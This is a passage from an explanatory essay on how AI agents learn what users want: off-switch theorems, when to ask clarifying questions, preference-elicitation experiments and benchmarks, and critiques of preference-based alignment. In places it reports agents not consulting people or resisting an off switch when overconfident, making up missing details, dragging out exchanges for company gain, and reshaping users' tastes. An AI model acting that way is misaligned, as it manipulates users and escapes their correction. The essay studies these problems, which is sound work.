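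OpenAI's account of how it trains ChatGPT describes reward signals and reinforcement learning, not an assistance game. Neth also observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. The theorems apply to machines that hold explicit probabilities and act on them, so they don't establish whether a language model that writes that it is unsure and asks a question would also let someone stop it.

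## How can a system get the information it lacks?

A system that lacks information about someone's preferences can get it from her own description of them or from her past choices. Ellis and Huang compared these two sources in their lottery experiment. They had 267 adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices while they wrote, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices, one from the participant's earlier choices and the other from her instructions.

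| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The easy choices revealed little because one lottery was clearly better and nearly everyone picked it. Two harder choices were enough to match the written instructions. People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's descriptions of the same choices were more than six times as long as people's instructions and predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than people's.

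Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Past choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions don't fit expected utility theory. Such a person might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with the chances divided by four, so the theory predicts the same preference. Ellis and Huang tested for four patterns of this kind. Each pattern a person showed lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and by 2.6 for predictions from choices. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well.

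Participants were poor judges of which agent understood them better. When the two agents differed in accuracy and participants had to pick one to act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Letting users decide how to communicate their preferences may therefore not make the best use of either source.

Lotteries are an unusually favourable case for learning from past choices. They consist only of sums of money and probabilities, the screen showed both, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. A flight has many more features, and a single sentence such as "I can't travel through that country" may reveal something that years of bookings don't. Lotteries also involve little temptation or embarrassment, either of which can make what people write differ from what they do. Ellis and Huang point out that when the two differ, it may be unclear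 which reflects a person's true preference, leaving no obvious standard for scoring the agents.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent doesn't need to know everything about a traveller, and each question takes some of her time. Decision theory gives a rule for when to ask:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a user wants the cheap flight, and that a right choice is worth 10 to her and a wrong one 0. Booking the cheap flight now is worth 7 on average. If the agent asks her first and her answer is always right, it will always choose correctly, so asking adds 3. If her answer is right only 80% of the time, because she misreads the question or hasn't thought about it, following it is worth 8 and asking adds 1. An answer that is right 70% of the time or less adds nothing, since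 the agent would do just as well by ignoring it. The agent should ask if the gain outweighs the inconvenience of interrupting her.

Whether an agent should ask a question depends on the stakes as well as on how unsure it is. Suppose an agent booking a flight to a wedding is 99% sure of the date, and a ticket for the wrong day would cost the user $1,000. It has no idea whether she prefers an aisle or a window seat, which matters $2 to her. On average, confirming the date is worth $10 and asking about the seat is worth $1. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask about the seat and not the date. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. In four kinds of task, including flight booking, the rule consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

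Some missing facts matter a lot to the person but don't affect the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candy maker whose records contain outdated prices. With the true prices, the best blend earns $2,800. If the recorded price of glucose syrup were right, the same blend would still be best but would earn $3,250, so an agent has no reason to ask about that price. If the recorded price of maltose were right, a different blend would be best and would earn $5,110, so the agent should ask about maltose. An agent that only tried to reduce its uncertainty might ask about both.

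The value of a question also depends on what else the agent knows. In another of their tasks, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. In the records, one vehicle must be back by 11:40, but its real deadline is 10:00. An agent that knows only the records can't find a plan that is sure to stay within 35% of the lowest possible cost under both deadlines. Once it knows all the other missing facts, it can find one that stays within 1%. Learning about a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but it makes a 14% difference once the agent knows the rest. An agent that considers its questions one at a time could easily fail to ask about the ride limit.

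An agent that is wrongly certain about what a person wants has no reason to ask, just as the overconfident robot in the off-switch game had no reason to wait. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot that kept only its single best estimate of a person's preferences never consulted her before acting.

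A person who supervises several agents also has to divide her attention among them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies tasks that compete for that attention. An agent that searches the files for a missing detail leaves her free to help the others, and an agent that has asked her a question can work on something else until she replies.

### Choosing the question

A question is most useful when the agent can't predict the answer because it doesn't know what the person wants. If the agent shows the traveller two flights that she would find equally good whether or not she minds waiting, she will choose at random and the agent will learn nothing. It learns much more by offering the $1,100 ticket with a 3-hour layover and the $950 one with a 26-hour layover. With the numbers used at the start, she picks the expensive ticket 18% of the time if she cares only about price and 96% of the time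 if she also counts each hour of layover as $20. If the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely, her answer gives it, on average, about 0.52 of the 1 bit it needs to be certain which is true.

The agent can also base each question on her previous answers. Suppose avoiding an hour of waiting is worth between $0 and $64 to her. The agent can ask whether she would pay $32 to avoid it, then ask about $16 or $48 depending on her answer, halving the range each time. If she answers without error, six questions determine the value to within a dollar.

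People can't answer every question that would be useful in theory. A traveller probably knows whether she can leave before 10:00, but not what an hour is worth to her in dollars. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which missing information is worth requesting in programming tasks and whether users can supply it. It also warns that extra questions can bring in irrelevant details that cancel out what the agent learns.

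Telling a model to ask good questions may not be enough. In experiments reported in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't produce the missing information. Li, Wu and Meng's training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that another model gives to the correct answer. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also rewards questions for the information they recover. Rewards like Li, Wu and Meng's require examples with a known correct answer, which are easier to find for facts than for someone's wishes.

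A company's interests can also influence what an agent asks. Benavoli and colleagues compare two robots that help a person choose a hotel. One proposes the option it expects to improve most on her current one, and the other proposes whatever she is most likely to accept. If the robot knows her preferences and she never errs, the second strategy lets it suggest any hotel even slightly better than her current one, so she may go through many suggestions before she gets the best hotel. They call this strategy "corporate" because companies that charge for use earn more from longer exchanges.

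Questions are particularly useful when two sources disagree. In the lottery experiment, the agent that knew someone's choices and the agent that had her instructions made different predictions in 25% of cases. Each pair had only two lotteries, so one agent had to be right whenever they disagreed. The agent with the choices was right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts and the other agent in about 11, which made the first about 3 percentage points more accurate overall. When Claude had both sources, it sided with the instructions in 67% of conflicts, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. Following instructions makes sense if someone has told a booking agent never to use a certain airline, but in this experiment her choices were a slightly better guide. An agent that asked her about every conflict, or about one choice in four, could have been right about 85% of the time, provided she answered as she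 would later choose.

### Testing instead of watching

An agent can also learn about someone by changing her circumstances and seeing how she responds. In an earlier example, an airline did this by telling a nervous traveller her real chance of missing a connection. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what such interventions can reveal about a person's biases.

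Suppose a woman eats at two restaurants, where 80% and 40% of the meals are good. She remembers half of her bad meals as good, so the restaurants seem to her to be good 90% and 70% of the time. A woman with a perfect memory would make the same choices if 90% and 70% of the meals really were good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where each woman eats can do no better than guess which one has the faulty memory, no matter how long they watch.

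An intervention can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more they expected good ones. Suppose a woman expects 90% of meals at her favourite restaurant to be good, with the confidence she would have after ten visits. The observer arranges for her next 20 meals there to be bad. If she judges them accurately, her expectation falls to 30% and she will probably go elsewhere. If she explains each one away and counts it as good, her expectation rises to 97% and she keeps coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures lets the observer tell biased people from accurate ones with arbitrarily small error, if the people are confident enough to begin with.

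The two results concern different biases, so they don't show that interventions succeed exactly where watching fails. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias, and their test may not work on a bias that doesn't depend on expectations. The test also shows only that she is biased, not which restaurant she would prefer if she weren't. It requires an assistant to secretly ruin 20 of her dinners, which few people would accept. Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version that never overrides her choice of restaurant, but it still relies on making things go wrong.

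### Do agents notice what is missing?

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps and ask about them. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or contradicting it. The agents could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only questions about the gaps. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows the results for the database tasks.

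| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

In the programming tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% with full information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. An agent that notices most gaps still fails many tasks, because missing one gap is enough to fail. If a task has four gaps and an agent has a 61% chance of finding each, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once.

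The benchmark makes these failures more common than they would be in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing, whereas a sensible guess is often good enough for a real user. Newer models have also replaced all four. But the results show that an agent can't ask all its questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions, which helped it solve more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't been trained on.

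Tang and colleagues measured whether agents ask about the facts that matter. For each of 43 planning tasks, they used a solver to identify which missing facts would change the best plan, and they included other facts that sounded just as important but made no difference. The four models they tested found 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, barely better than an agent that asks without considering the decision. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts.

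The test did not allow the person with the missing facts to answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?", though a real dispatcher might have answered with exactly the right fact. But after an agent proposed a wrong plan, human participants failed to mention the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Benchmarks that rely on such simulated users may therefore underestimate how much agents need to ask.

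Other studies have found that agents can ask too few or too many questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which ten models consistently asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation, and in which agents tended to make up missing details. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions equally often can differ substantially in how well they recognise when a question is needed, so counting questions is not enough to tell a good agent from a bad one.

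### Options that a person cannot rank

A system learns less from asking a question when the person has no settled answer. Suppose a traveller can either visit her parents or take a trip with an old friend. The visit would be better for her family and the trip for her friendship, and she has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. If the system asks her to choose, she may pick the visit today and the trip tomorrow.

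Benavoli and colleagues explain why a system will probably mistake this for error. They suppose she has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly each time. Say the visit is better by 4 for her family and worse by 3 for her friendship, and the weight on family averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the visit whenever the weight is above 3/7, or about 0.43, which happens 76% of the time. If she gets the same choice twice, she will contradict herself in 36% of cases.

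Now suppose another option is better than the visit by 0.5 for both her family and her friendship. The average difference between the visit and the trip is also 0.5, but she chooses this new option over the visit every time, because it is better however she weighs family against friendship. She follows a consistent rule in both cases. A system that assumes one fixed level of noise can't fit both, and will estimate that she is unreliable when she faces a hard trade-off. A robot with no uncertainty about its own estimate then has a reason not to consult her.

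They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. They prove that if a person is rational and can give this answer, a robot never does worse by leaving the decision to her. The answer has to be distinct from a tie. A $5 discount on one of two flights would decide the choice if she were indifferent between them, but $5 off the train fare won't help her choose between a week with her parents and a week with her friend if she can't rank them. A reward model that recorded both cases as ties would predict that a small discount decides both.

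Allowing this answer also has drawbacks. Annotators could use it to avoid difficult comparisons, which would leave the system with less data on the trade-offs where mistakes matter most. The system still has to do something, too. It could hold both bookings for the traveller's week off until she decides, but an agent that must choose at once needs a default, and her preferences don't supply one.

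### Preferences that form or change along the way

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference only when asked about it, using whatever cues the question provides. In a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people rated a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers were equivalent. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

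A booking agent could influence a traveller in the same way by describing a connection as "on time 80% of the time" or "late 20% of the time". If the agent asks both ways and gets the same answer, it has some evidence of a settled preference. If the answers differ, the wording probably decided at least one of them. Asking more questions may not help, because her first answer can affect the next. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. An agent that makes her choose between two cities she hardly cares about may therefore create the preference it records.

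Systems can also change what people want over time. Suppose a listener gets 5 units of enjoyment a day from jazz and 3 from pop. A recommendation system plays her pop until her tastes change, and she then gets 4 from pop and 1 from jazz. Pop is 2 units a day worse for her than jazz by her original tastes, but 3 units better by her new ones. Judging a system by her satisfaction with its latest recommendation rewards it for giving her tastes that are easy to satisfy.

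Judging the system only by her original tastes has problems too, because that standard would count against a teacher who helps a bored student come to love mathematics. Kanwal and Tran propose to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences instead of treating those preferences as a fixed target. Among other things, they want changes to be free of manipulation and people to endorse them on reflection. The second test is hard to apply. If the system asks the listener whether she approves of her new tastes, she will answer with the tastes it has given her, and the question itself may influence her answer. Comparing her with similar listeners who didn't use the system would show how much it had changed her, but not whether the change was good.

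### Are preferences the right target?

Critics conclude from such cases that alignment research relies too heavily on preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never defined values. The sample probably overstates how common these practices are in the field, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback. The sample also ends in 2024. Still, using preferences as a stand-in for values is hard to defend without defining values.

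Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make two main objections to relying on preferences. One is that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, such as addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family's expectations. The other is that a ranking doesn't contain reasons. Suppose a traveller avoids long layovers because her medicine has to stay cold. An agent that sees only her bookings may conclude that she dislikes waiting, and never offer her a long layover at an airport hotel with a refrigerator. If it had asked why she avoids long layovers, it could have found that option.

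Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the preference framework by ignoring choices made under conditions such as addiction, by correcting for biases, or by including people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair relies on a judgement from outside the framework, such as what counts as addiction. They add that even choosing which questions to ask requires a theory of value. For example, to learn whether someone values integrity, a system has to think to ask whether she would tell a hurtful truth, or whether she would keep a promise that goes against her own interests.

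This criticism is correct, and it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that separating preferences from mistakes in behaviour requires a normative assumption. But it also applies to the alternative proposed by Edelman and colleagues. They want systems to use structured models that distinguish lasting values from passing impulses, and somebody has to decide which are which. They acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

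Those who want to keep preferences can also argue that the framework can be extended. Benavoli and colleagues handle incomparable options by representing a person's preferences with several utility functions, and they give some instructions, such as an order to shut down, strict priority over everything else. Preferences are also easier to test than values. Ellis and Huang could compare an agent's predictions with what people later chose, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a system has learned someone's values correctly. And a system that works from preferences is less likely to overrule a person because her choice doesn't fit its list of legitimate values.

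*Position* (2026) rejects preference matching for another reason. It argues that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate and still harm society, so developers should set a floor of objectives that no preference may override. This would exclude many things people want. Developers could still use preference learning above the floor, but people would have to agree on where to set it.

The dispute matters less for a travel booking than one would expect from the general arguments. The traveller can give her reasons, look at the result and complain, so an agent can treat her preferences as evidence about what she cares about and revise its view when that evidence turns out to be misleading. The critics' case is much stronger when the system has shaped the preferences it learns from. An app that has made someone dependent on it can predict her choices perfectly, and more data about those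 choices won't show whether she is better off.
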